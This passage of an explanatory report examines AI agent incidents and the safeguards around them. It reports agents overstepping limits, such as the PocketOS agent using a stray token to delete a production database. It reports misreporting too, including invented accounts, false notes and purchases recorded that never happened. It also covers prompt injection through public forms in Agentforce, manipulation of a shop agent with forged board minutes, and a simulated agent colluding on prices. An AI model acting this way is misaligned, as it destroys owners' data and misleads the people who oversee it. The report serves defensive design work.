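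**Private data.** An agent without access to records can explain the returns policy but can't tell a customer where their parcel is. The operator can let it see only the logged-in customer's records, so a stranger who takes control of the agent gets only their own order history. But customers who can't log in then have to wait for a person, and the agent can't check whether other buyers have reported the same fault. This restriction is harder to apply to an agent that processes sales enquiries for staff, because it may need access to many customers' records. PromptArmor describes a Salesforce setting that replaces sensitive details with placeholders before the model receives them. This reduces what the agent can leak, but also prevents the model from using those details.

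If the agent can't send emails or produce links and images, a stranger who filled in a form and left has no obvious way to receive the data. However, customers also don't get tracking links or confirmation emails. In a public live chat, the operator can't cut off the stranger's access to the agent's output, because the agent replies directly to the stranger. The operator therefore has to separate the stranger's text from the records or restrict which records the agent can see.

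These removals prevent leaks, but not everything a deceived agent might do. An agent that can't send any data out can still issue a refund or overwrite a customer's address. They also do nothing about a thief with a stolen token, as a comparison of the main remedies shows:

| Measure | Theft of Drift's tokens | Planted text in Agentforce |
|---|---|---|
| A model that resists injection better | No effect | Makes a leak less likely |
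| Approved web addresses only | No effect | Blocks leaks through other addresses |
| Separating strangers' text from records | No effect | Keeps the instructions away from the records |
| Tokens that expire quickly | Shortens the theft, unless the thief can renew them | No effect |
| Permission to read fewer records | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to leak |

### Similar leaks in 2026

Agentforce had the same design fault a year later. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, a set of flaws that the security company Zenity published in September 2026. A stranger could hide instructions in a public enquiry form. When an agent later processed the enquiry, it could send out company names and deal sizes by a route that the Trusted URLs control didn't catch. Zenity reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce finished fixing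 the bypass on 18 August. The researchers noted that an attacker could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach.

Another Agentforce flaw, PipeLeak, had become public in April. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that the attack also began with a public form, but sent the data out by email. Salesforce fixed the flaw and emphasised settings that require human approval. Critics said that requiring approval undermined the point of having an autonomous agent.

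The ForcedLeak and SalesBleed fixes each blocked a route for sending data out but left strangers' text next to private records. This is understandable because blocking an address disrupts a customer's work less than redesigning the agent. But an agent can send data out in many ways, and the operator has to find them all. Separating strangers' text from private records doesn't depend on finding every route.

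Salesforce has since made it easier to restrict an agent's access. On 3 December 2026 it announced Agent Identity, a set of controls over what each agent can read and do (Dotson, 2026, *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*). Desiree Motamedi, Salesforce's marketing chief, said that some agents had been receiving the same permissions as their user. With the new controls, an agent might read account details and draft an email, but a person would have to review the email before it was sent. This review would take staff time, and it would guard against leaks by email only if reviewers read the drafts carefully. It is too soon to know whether customers will use the narrower settings.

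SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) groups the Drift case with later token thefts through Gainsight and Klue, two other companies whose software connects to Salesforce. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* reports that on 11 June 2026 an attacker used a compromised GitHub token to insert code into Klue's systems and collect customers' access and refresh tokens. Salesforce alerted Klue on 12 June. Klue replaced its credentials that morning and, according to Datadog's timeline, had revoked all its customers' tokens by the next day.

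This response was much faster than in the Drift case, but it still came too late for many customers. A *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports confirmed losses at more than a dozen organisations, several of them security companies. One was Huntress, which lost business contacts, price quotes and sales notes. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Huntress traced the break-in to a credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype and never switched off.

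Klue has since banned the type of GitHub token the attacker used and moved its programming work to credentials that expire automatically. Its published list of improvements doesn't include reducing what its customers' Salesforce tokens permit. Yet Datadog Security Labs found that such limits had blocked some of the attacker's requests, because the account Klue was using didn't have permission to read the requested records.

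## Operations: the PocketOS database deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent used by PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, found a powerful token on a company computer and used it to delete the company's live database. Unlike in the Drift case, nobody had stolen any tokens, and no outsider had sent the agent any text.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a volume, roughly a virtual hard disk, at the hosting company Railway. Railway's customers can manage their volumes by hand on a dashboard or through its API, which accepts commands from other programs.

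### From a credential mismatch to a deleted volume

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, looked for a token that would allow the deletion, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

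The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's ID. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds. He was monitoring the agent at the time, according to The Guardian's *Claude AI Agent's Confession After Deleting a Firm's Entire Database* (2026).

The volume and its backups vanished from the dashboard, and the newest other copy was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

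Railway has confirmed the central facts. Its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the same command and confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account and that the API deleted the volume immediately. But Railway could see only the requests that reached it. Crane is the only source for the job in staging, the mismatch, the search for a token, the rules the agent had been working under, the nine seconds and the disruption at the rental businesses. Crane doesn't appear to have published the full session log, which could confirm or refute most of these details.

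### Dates, durations and the recovery

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane's post of Saturday 25 April dates it to "yesterday afternoon", and the AI Incident Database and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* give the same date. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, describes Sunday as the day after the incident, which wrongly places the deletion on Saturday.

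News reports also mix up several durations.

| Reported time | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 9 seconds | The deletion itself |
| 10 minutes | From the deletion to Crane's first public message to Railway |
| 30 hours | From the deletion to Crane's long post, with recent data still missing |
| About two days | From the deletion to the recovery of the recent data |
| 30 minutes | From direct contact between Crane and Railway's chief executive to the recovery |

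The "30-hour outage" in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is therefore a misreading. Nobody has published a measured length for the outage. When Crane wrote his post, his customers were already working again from the three-month-old copy, with large gaps in the data. The Guardian reports that restoring that copy took more than two days, but Crane's post is better evidence because he wrote it at the time.

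The recent data came back on Sunday 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows Crane's announcement dated 27 April, which would fit a post from late Sunday in America. Both sides confirm the recovery, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as a data centre fire, whether or not a customer has set up its own backups. It has not specified which copy it used for PocketOS. The deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on the dashboard, so they may have survived too.

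The repair took half an hour, but PocketOS waited two days for it, unaware all weekend that its data still existed. Crane later said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in the moment he found out. That is hard to reconcile with Crane's own post, in which Cooper answers the first messages by saying that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

### How Railway and Cursor responded

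Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had used a fully permissioned token on a part of the API that lacked Railway's usual delay. Railway added the delay that week, extended it to backups, and promised to make clearer how much access each token gives. Cooper called that part of the API "legacy", but Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed the command for customers to use.

Railway also recommends its connector for AI agents, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But even with the connector, an agent could still use a token left in a file on the computer, as the PocketOS agent did. Railway's Guardrails product had two rules in force at the time, which restricted how services connect to the public internet and did not cover deletion.

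Cursor seems to have made no public statement about PocketOS, but its staff have answered customers with similar complaints. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* (2026), a customer reports that on 13 May an agent that had been asked only to "sync" some code wrote a faulty deletion command, which removed about 250 GB from a live Windows server. Cursor replied that its engineers knew of "this class of issue" and were working on better safeguards for terminal commands. It advised customers to approve destructive commands by hand. In another thread, *Your AI assistant completely deleted all my files from my computer*, Cursor says that the agent runs commands when the user asks or under automatic rules that the user has set.

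### Limits that might have stopped the deletion

Crane says the agent had safety rules in both Cursor's built-in prompt and PocketOS's project rules. The rule about destructive commands in his post covers only git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, and forbids such commands unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the database through a request to Railway, not a git command, so it broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. A broader rule would have made the deletion less likely, but no written instruction could have ruled it out.

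A token that permitted only domain changes would have prevented the deletion, but Railway may not have offered one. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Railway answered that he could have chosen a token limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Both are partly right, because The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, went through Railway's token creation process and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within its environment. A token that could change production's web domains could therefore also delete production's volumes. If Crane needed the token for live domains, as seems likely, choosing the narrowest scope would have protected his other projects but not this database.

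PocketOS kept its test environment separate from production, and the agent was working in the test environment, but the account-wide token worked in both. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. A shared ID is plausible because Railway's API guide distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and the agent's command named only the volume. Railway hasn't confirmed this explanation.

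Separating test work from production would have stopped the deletion if it had also kept tokens valid in production off computers used for test work. But test copies drift from the real system, so a fix that works in one may fail in the other. In Latent Space's *Railway*, a podcast interview from before 19 May, Cooper proposes giving the agent a temporary copy of production, with personal details masked, and letting it try its changes there. He has a commercial interest in the idea, since Railway is building the tools for it.

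Railway's dashboard asks people to confirm some deletions, but its API required no confirmation. Crane proposed making the caller type the volume's name, or approve the deletion by text message or email. Only the second would have been a real obstacle, because an agent that can find a token can also type a name, but it can't answer a message on Crane's phone unless it has access to the phone too. The Daily WTF was sceptical because most cloud companies' APIs don't require confirmation. Companies run overnight scripts that create and delete test systems, and these would be of little use if they had to wait for someone to answer a text message. But Railway could have limited the requirement to production volumes.

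Cursor could have asked for approval as well. Crane doesn't say in his post whether PocketOS let the agent run terminal commands automatically. If it did, Cursor's file protection wouldn't have helped, because it covers Cursor's editing tools and not terminal commands, as Cursor's staff explain in *Critical incident*. If Cursor had asked, Crane would have seen a line of code containing a long ID, with nothing to identify the volume as production. He might have noticed the word "delete", but he might also have clicked yes, as paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did for most dangerous commands.

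### Limits that only shorten the recovery

Railway's dashboard used delayed deletion. When someone deleted a volume there, the system emailed the customer a link to restore it, and a background job removed the data after 48 hours. The API deleted volumes without the delay or the email.

Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have let him undo it himself on Friday afternoon, and nobody would have arrived on Saturday to find their booking gone. The delay wouldn't have stopped the agent from sending the request, and the rental businesses might still have lost service for a while. It was probably the easiest of the missing limits to add, since it didn't depend on anyone choosing the right token and Railway had already built it for the dashboard.

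An agent also shouldn't be able to turn off the delay. In August 2026 a customer asked Railway to remove an unwanted volume immediately, and the support bot replied in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody could shorten the delay. That was inconvenient for the customer, but it also prevents a confused agent from getting the delay shortened by asking.

The delay protects only against the commands it covers. In May, after the change, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a live volume. Railway explained that the 48-hour delay applies to deleting a volume, not to wiping it, which empties the volume but leaves it in place. In August, Railway still warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent could also log in to the database and delete the records, which a delay on deleting volumes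 would not prevent.

A backup stored elsewhere covers these cases too. It limits what the customer loses, though it can't prevent the deletion. PocketOS had such a copy, and without it the rental businesses couldn't have worked at all that weekend, but it was three months old. With a nightly copy, they would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months.

One Railway user describes the usual backup method in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*. A scheduled program exports the database each day and sends the file to a different storage company. If the storage key is on the computer that runs the export and permits deletion, an agent that finds it can delete the backup too, so that key should only permit adding files. Someone also has to restore the file occasionally to check that the backup works.

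### Replit and DataTalks.Club

The best-known earlier case happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with the agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. The agent still ran a command that wiped his production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

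The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. The agent was developing the application directly against the live database, so it had the access it needed to delete the data. It told Lemkin that it had panicked and that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything. With these changes, Replit's software would enforce such restrictions, so users wouldn't have to rely on the agent following instructions.

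In March 2026 Alexey Grigorev described a similar loss at DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses. He was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems according to a list of what it manages. The agent loaded an old list that included the course platform, then ran the command that destroys everything on the list. This deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the data about a day later. He put much of the blame on himself for letting the agent run such commands without checking them.

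In all three cases, the agent's task didn't require deleting live data, but its credentials allowed it to. Each owner believed for a time that the recent data was permanently lost, then got it back because the hosting company had a copy or a feature that the owner didn't know about or had been told wouldn't work.

That is a poor thing to rely on. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. That model was newer than the one at PocketOS, so Crane's point that he had paid for the best model available still applies, even though Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 a week before his database was deleted. A better model may make this mistake less often, but nobody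 has published a rate for either model, and one can't be calculated from these cases because they are known through their owners' own accounts.

### Why the "confession" explains little

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent's reply began with a rule against guessing that included a swear word, then listed the principles it had violated. It said it had guessed when it should have checked, and had acted without being asked. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record", and most headlines did the same.

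A language model keeps no record of its motives to consult later. The agent answered Crane by reading the conversation so far, including the rules and the command it had sent, and producing a likely reply to an angry question. The Daily WTF points out that the model could name the broken rules because they were in that text. Live Science adds that agents are known to tend to please their users, and a user who demands an explanation for a disaster will probably find an apology more fitting than a defence. Other agents have produced similar apologies. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes one from an agent that deleted 48,000 files in September 2026.

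The agent's reply has some value because a session log would show whether, as it claims, the agent didn't read Railway's documentation before acting. The claim that it "guessed" is harder to check. A log could support it only if the agent had written out its reasoning before sending the command, and even then the written reasoning might be incomplete. Such statements deserve limited trust, since the Replit agent's explanation was wrong about something as simple as whether the data could be restored.

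Futurism notes that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. The agent's confession is the only source for the claim that it meant to delete only a staging volume. An operator who took the confession at face value might add a rule telling the agent to check volume IDs. The command and the token's scope, which Railway confirmed independently, are better grounds for deciding what to fix.

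### Was this an ordinary access-control failure?

The Daily WTF regards the agent as one factor among several. PocketOS left a powerful key in a readable file, didn't study how its host handled backups, and stopped making independent copies. Any of these could have led to disaster without AI. Crane accepts part of this account, saying in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

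An incident on 13 April, eleven days earlier, is good evidence for this view. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how another Railway customer, trying to fix a database with two conflicting volumes, deleted the wrong one with the same API command. The customer writes "I deleted" and doesn't mention an agent, though one may have been involved. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, but didn't mention disaster backups. So Railway's staff knew of the gap before the PocketOS deletion, and knew that a customer had just lost a production database because of it.

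The view is also right about the remedies, because a token with narrower permissions, a delay before deletion and a backup stored separately work the same way whether the request comes from an agent, a tired employee or a thief.

PocketOS's setup was unsafe, but the agent probably made a difference too. A script written to work in staging would have tried the mismatched credential, received an error and stopped, whereas the agent looked for another way to proceed. A script written to change web domains would have used the powerful token every day for years without deleting anything, because nobody had written a deletion into it. With scripts alone, the fault in the setup could have stayed harmless indefinitely.

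An employee could have done that too, but one who had to search through unrelated files for a key while fixing a test system would usually ask someone first. Abdelwahab argues that people know why they are running a command and what "production" means to the business, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. Railway has a motive for stressing the agent's part, and the customer of 13 April shows that people confuse volumes as well. But that customer meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas nobody at PocketOS meant to delete anything, if Crane's account is accurate.

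The agent's speed added little to the damage, though headlines stressed it most. A single API request takes a few seconds whether a person or an agent sends it, and a person could not have cancelled it after sending it either.

The agent, then, changed how likely the existing faults were to cause harm. No one has measured whether an agent is more likely to delete a database than a junior engineer with the same access. Cooper told Latent Space that for an agent working directly on production, without safe copies to work on, destroying the database is "not a matter of if, but when". For an operator, the practical difference is which credentials count as the agent's. As far as Crane knew, PocketOS had given its agent only a job in staging, but in practice the agent also had every key in every file it could open.

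## Running a shop: Anthropic's Project Vend

Jer Crane noticed within ten minutes that his database was gone, but an operator whose agent sells goods slightly too cheaply may notice nothing for weeks, because each sale goes through normally and the customer is happy. Anthropic saw such losses build up in 2025, when it put Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, provided the equipment and physical labour.

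Anthropic published two reports in 2025 under the main title *Project Vend*, one in June on the first phase and one in December on the second. In mid-November, Anthropic also let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try the agent. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine there, describes the trial in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

| Trial | Length | Claude model | Starting money | Who approved purchases | Result |
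|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, phase one | About a month | Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | Not stated; Andon Labs acted as wholesaler | Lost money |
| Anthropic, phase two | Several months | Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Not stated | A person, every time | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Newspaper, first version | About a week | Sonnet 3.7 | $1,000 | A person, every time | More than $1,000 in the red |
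| Newspaper, second version | About two weeks | Sonnet 4.5 | No new sum stated | The agent alone, up to $80 an order | Gave everything away again |

Anthropic published graphs of the office shop's results but stated no total loss or profit for either phase.

### What the agent could do alone

The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius. Its prompt told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. In phase one it had these tools:

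- web search, for finding products and suppliers
- email, for ordering stock and requesting physical work
- notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once
- the office chat service, Slack, for talking to customers
- a control that changed prices at the checkout.

Claudius decided by itself what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and what to tell customers. It could also give discounts or free items without approval. It needed people to stock the fridge, and its emails could reach only Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler. In phase two Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. People therefore controlled the shop's spending, but nobody checked the prices it charged.

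### Selling too cheaply

An employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Others wanted one too, and Claudius began quoting prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost. It bought a large batch and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value during phase one.

A fixed rule in the checkout software would have prevented this. The software can store what the shop paid for each item and reject any lower price. For special orders, it can block payment until it has the supplier's price. The shop would then need a person's permission to clear old stock at a loss, which seems a small inconvenience. In phase two, Anthropic chose a softer remedy and made the purchase price always visible to the agent. Claudius then kept a profit margin on most ordinary sales, though newer models and better research tools also helped. It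 still sold shop-branded hats very cheaply, and Anthropic isn't sure why.

A minimum price does not prevent missed profits. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the neighbouring staff fridge had the same drink for free. Avoiding these mistakes would require better judgement, from a better model or from a person.

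Discounts did more lasting damage to Claudius's pricing. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, and others then used them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

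Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. A narrower tool would have limited the resulting losses. If the checkout had rejected discounts above 10%, Claudius could still have promised 25% in the chat, but the till would have charged the higher price. The operator might still have had to honour the promise, as Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, but it would have heard about the problem from the first disappointed customer.

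### Invented accounts and bad bargains

Customers could pay through Venmo, an American payment app, but for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account it had made up. The shop's code already contained the right account, so the model had no need to type it. Phase two added a tool that creates payment links, which mostly solves this problem and also lets the agent collect the money before it orders the goods. The model can still type a false account number into a chat message, so it would be sensible to add a sign on the fridge saying that customers should pay only at the checkout.

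Claudius invented other facts. On 31 March 2025 it reported a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked, and the next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. The false note is more serious for a shop because the agent uses its notes as its memory. An operator should therefore get balances and orders from the checkout and the suppliers rather than rely on the agent's notes.

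In phase two, employees began proposing unusual deals. A product engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its supervising agent were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, $260 in all, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. At a market price of $1.30 a pound, the shop would have had to cover a difference of $260, and the contract set no limit on how much it could owe. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts.

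When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum. Employees also tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price.

Removing a tool wouldn't have prevented the onion deal or the job offer, since the agent needed only to write messages. A fixed rule can still contain such agreements: the agent may sell listed goods at listed prices, and any other agreement has no effect until a named employee signs it. The operator should tell customers this rule in advance. A better model might remember the onion law, but the next proposal will involve some other law, and the operator can't test the model on every law.

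### What Anthropic changed in phase two

Besides the newer models, Claudius received software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a tool for setting reminders. Another agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts and other branded goods. A third, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on Claudius's financial requests. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

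Anthropic counts required procedures among the changes that helped most. Claudius now had to research a new product's cost and delivery time before answering a request. Its prices rose and its quoted delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic describes this as forcing the agent to follow procedures, though the requirement was only an instruction in the prompt. A stricter version would have the quotation tool return an error until the research tool had supplied a price.

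Anthropic also credits the research tools, better prompts and the clear division of work between Claudius and Clothius. It made these changes over the same months and never tested them separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Anthropic says the customers, who were its own staff, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. That would have improved the figures even if the agent had stayed the same.

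The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, was a disappointment. After it started, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount cost it only part. Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused. That approval rate, roughly 89%, is close to the rate at which people approved Claude Code's permission requests. In one message it also miscalculated the distance to its revenue target by $63.55, an error that using a spreadsheet would have avoided.

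Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive. It notes that both agents ran on the same model and had the same blind spots, as they did over the onions. The shift from discounts to refunds suggests that a cap should cover the combined value of discounts, refunds, credits and gifts, because a cap on discounts alone leaves the agent other ways to be generous.

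### Three weeks at The Wall Street Journal

While only a few colleagues could message the first version of the newspaper's agent, it said it would never order a PlayStation 5. The newspaper then let nearly 70 journalists message it. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

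Around the same time, it bought a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, then gave them all away. Stern later returned the PlayStation, which may be why the loss is hundreds of dollars in the article's headline but more than $1,000 in its text.

According to The Wall Street Journal, Stern had to approve every purchase in this version, but the PlayStation purchase evidently still went through. Stern was writing an article about the experiment and presumably wanted to see what would happen, so the case is weak evidence of how a shop manager would have decided. It does show that requiring approval protects an operator only if the person approving has a reason to refuse.

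The second version, with the newer model and Seymour Cash, could place orders of up to $80 on its own. That limit would have stopped it from buying a PlayStation without approval, but would not have protected the budget. Stern mentions no daily limit, and twelve $80 orders would use $960 of the original $1,000.

For a while, this version resisted requests for lower prices. Long then produced a forged document about the company's legal purpose and forged minutes saying that the board had suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius warned Seymour Cash that the minutes appeared to be fraudulent, and Seymour Cash demanded confirmation from a real board member. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour Cash accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again.

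Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long message history had made the agent lose track of its goals. Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team behind the experiment, added that this model had fewer safeguards than the one the company offers to customers. Either explanation may be right, and a better model might have resisted longer. But the agent gave in even after spotting the fraud, so recognising the forgery wasn't enough to prevent it from working. If the checkout had accepted a price of zero only from a logged-in employee, the forged minutes could have convinced both agents without changing any prices.

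### Later shops and newer models

Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, says in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that the office machine kept improving. He says it was doing so well after six months that it had become boring, and after a year he doubts that people could do much better. He gives no financial accounts to support this, and his company now offers a platform for running businesses with agents.

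About 25 journalists at Fortune tested another of the company's agents before a conference in June 2026 by asking it to buy supplies and trying to trick it. It did better than the newspaper's agent by rejecting a forged letter on a hotel's notepaper, but Fortune's journalists had far less time to try to manipulate it. Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the event, though nobody had tricked it into doing so.

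In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco, managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, who found that the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 in five months. The reporter wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions, whereas Petersson describes his businesses as having no human decision-makers. If the reporter is right, human approval did not prevent the losses, which came mostly from a lack of customers and the cost of running the model.

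Luna also dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the staff policy it had written and needed a reminder. Ordinary scheduling software could have counted the late arrivals and applied the policy from the start.

The newest models have not yet shown that they can trade at a profit with real money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, lists 15 online businesses run by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All 15 lost money, from $18 to $503 each and $2,742 in total, and together they made 12 sales. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business started with $1,000 and had no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 because it spent little, and it sold nothing. The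 test measures caution in spending more than skill in trading, because few new businesses of any kind recover their starting costs in 77 hours.

A more skilful model can also cause a different kind of harm. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (roughly, "Claude Opus 5 became 'ruthless' running a vending machine"; Сизов, 2026) describes a simulation in which several models ran competing machines. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell water for at least $2.15 a bottle, then charged $2.14 itself. Each bottle had cost $1.50, so a rule against selling below cost would have allowed all of these prices. Yet it is illegal in the United States and many other countries for competitors to agree on a minimum price. Customers would pay more under such an agreement, while the operator's accounts would look better.

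### Losses that look like sales

Suppose a shop buys an item for $3 and sells it for $4. A 25% discount lowers the price to $3 and removes the whole profit. At 300 sales a week, the shop gives up $300, but only $1 on each sale. The payment system accepts every payment as valid, and an alarm set for any single loss above $50 never goes off. The agent is also within its permissions, because setting prices is its job.

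Customers don't report these errors, because they gain from them. Someone who bought a tungsten cube below cost is more likely to tell a friend than to complain, and the friend then asks for the same price.

The operator therefore has to look at totals. It can set a weekly budget for all concessions and have the checkout refuse more once the budget is used up. It can also suspend the agent's control over prices if the week's profit margin falls below a set level. Both rules will sometimes block a refund that a customer deserves, which a person then has to handle. Such a shop can lose at most the cash its agent can spend plus the stock it can give away, as long as the agent can't commit the shop to anything like the onion contract.

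The two office trials don't establish how fast a real shop would lose money. Anthropic and Andon Labs set up both, the sums were small, and many of the customers were enjoying themselves. A real shop might lose money more slowly, since few ordinary shoppers would write 140 messages to get free snacks. But the losses could also be faster, because Anthropic's employees and the journalists had no wish to ruin the business, and a dishonest customer who found a phrase that worked could use it every day or sell it to others.

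Totals also depend on accurate records. The newspaper's machine had no locks or sensors, and Claudius learned of a sale only when a customer tapped the screen. If someone took a drink without paying, the agent's records listed it as in the fridge until Stern counted the cans.

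## Shopping and paying for a customer

Anthropic ran the checkout, so it could have capped its shop agent's discounts. A shop has no such control over an agent that a customer sends to buy something. The shop receives an order with a valid card number and a delivery address, and it has to decide whether the customer asked for the goods. The agent may have misunderstood, or someone may have misled it. If the customer later disputes the payment, the shop may lose both the money and the goods.

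Card payments developed on the assumption that the cardholder presses "buy". Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead relies on a signed record of what the customer allowed. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops passkeys, a replacement for passwords (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

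### What the customer signs

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current version, the customer signs two "mandates". The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment, including the customer's digital wallet. The signatures are cryptographic, so anyone who checks them can detect a change to either mandate.

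A customer who is present at the end of the purchase signs the finished order, much as in ordinary online shopping. The case is harder when a customer asks for "running shoes under $120" and leaves the agent to complete the purchase.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the standard limit on goods is a list of acceptable product IDs, so the agent can't just put "running shoes" in the mandate. It has to search first and propose specific products, such as a red pair and a blue pair in the customer's size from one named shop. If the agent leaves the list out, the customer's signature authorizes any product the shop sells within the price limit.

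The price limit is inclusive, so "under $120" becomes 11,999 cents. It applies to the final payment, including any delivery charge. The documentation specifies a whole number of cents, but the example beside that instruction gives a maximum of 100.50. If one program wrote 12,000 to mean cents and another read it as dollars, a $120 limit would become $12,000.

The agent passes its draft to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. The customer reads the terms there and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The signed mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without that key.

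They can also carry an expiry time. The documentation's examples last an hour, and AP2 recommends the shortest period that allows the agent to finish. A customer waiting for a sale might need several weeks, which gives an attacker just as long to mislead the agent.

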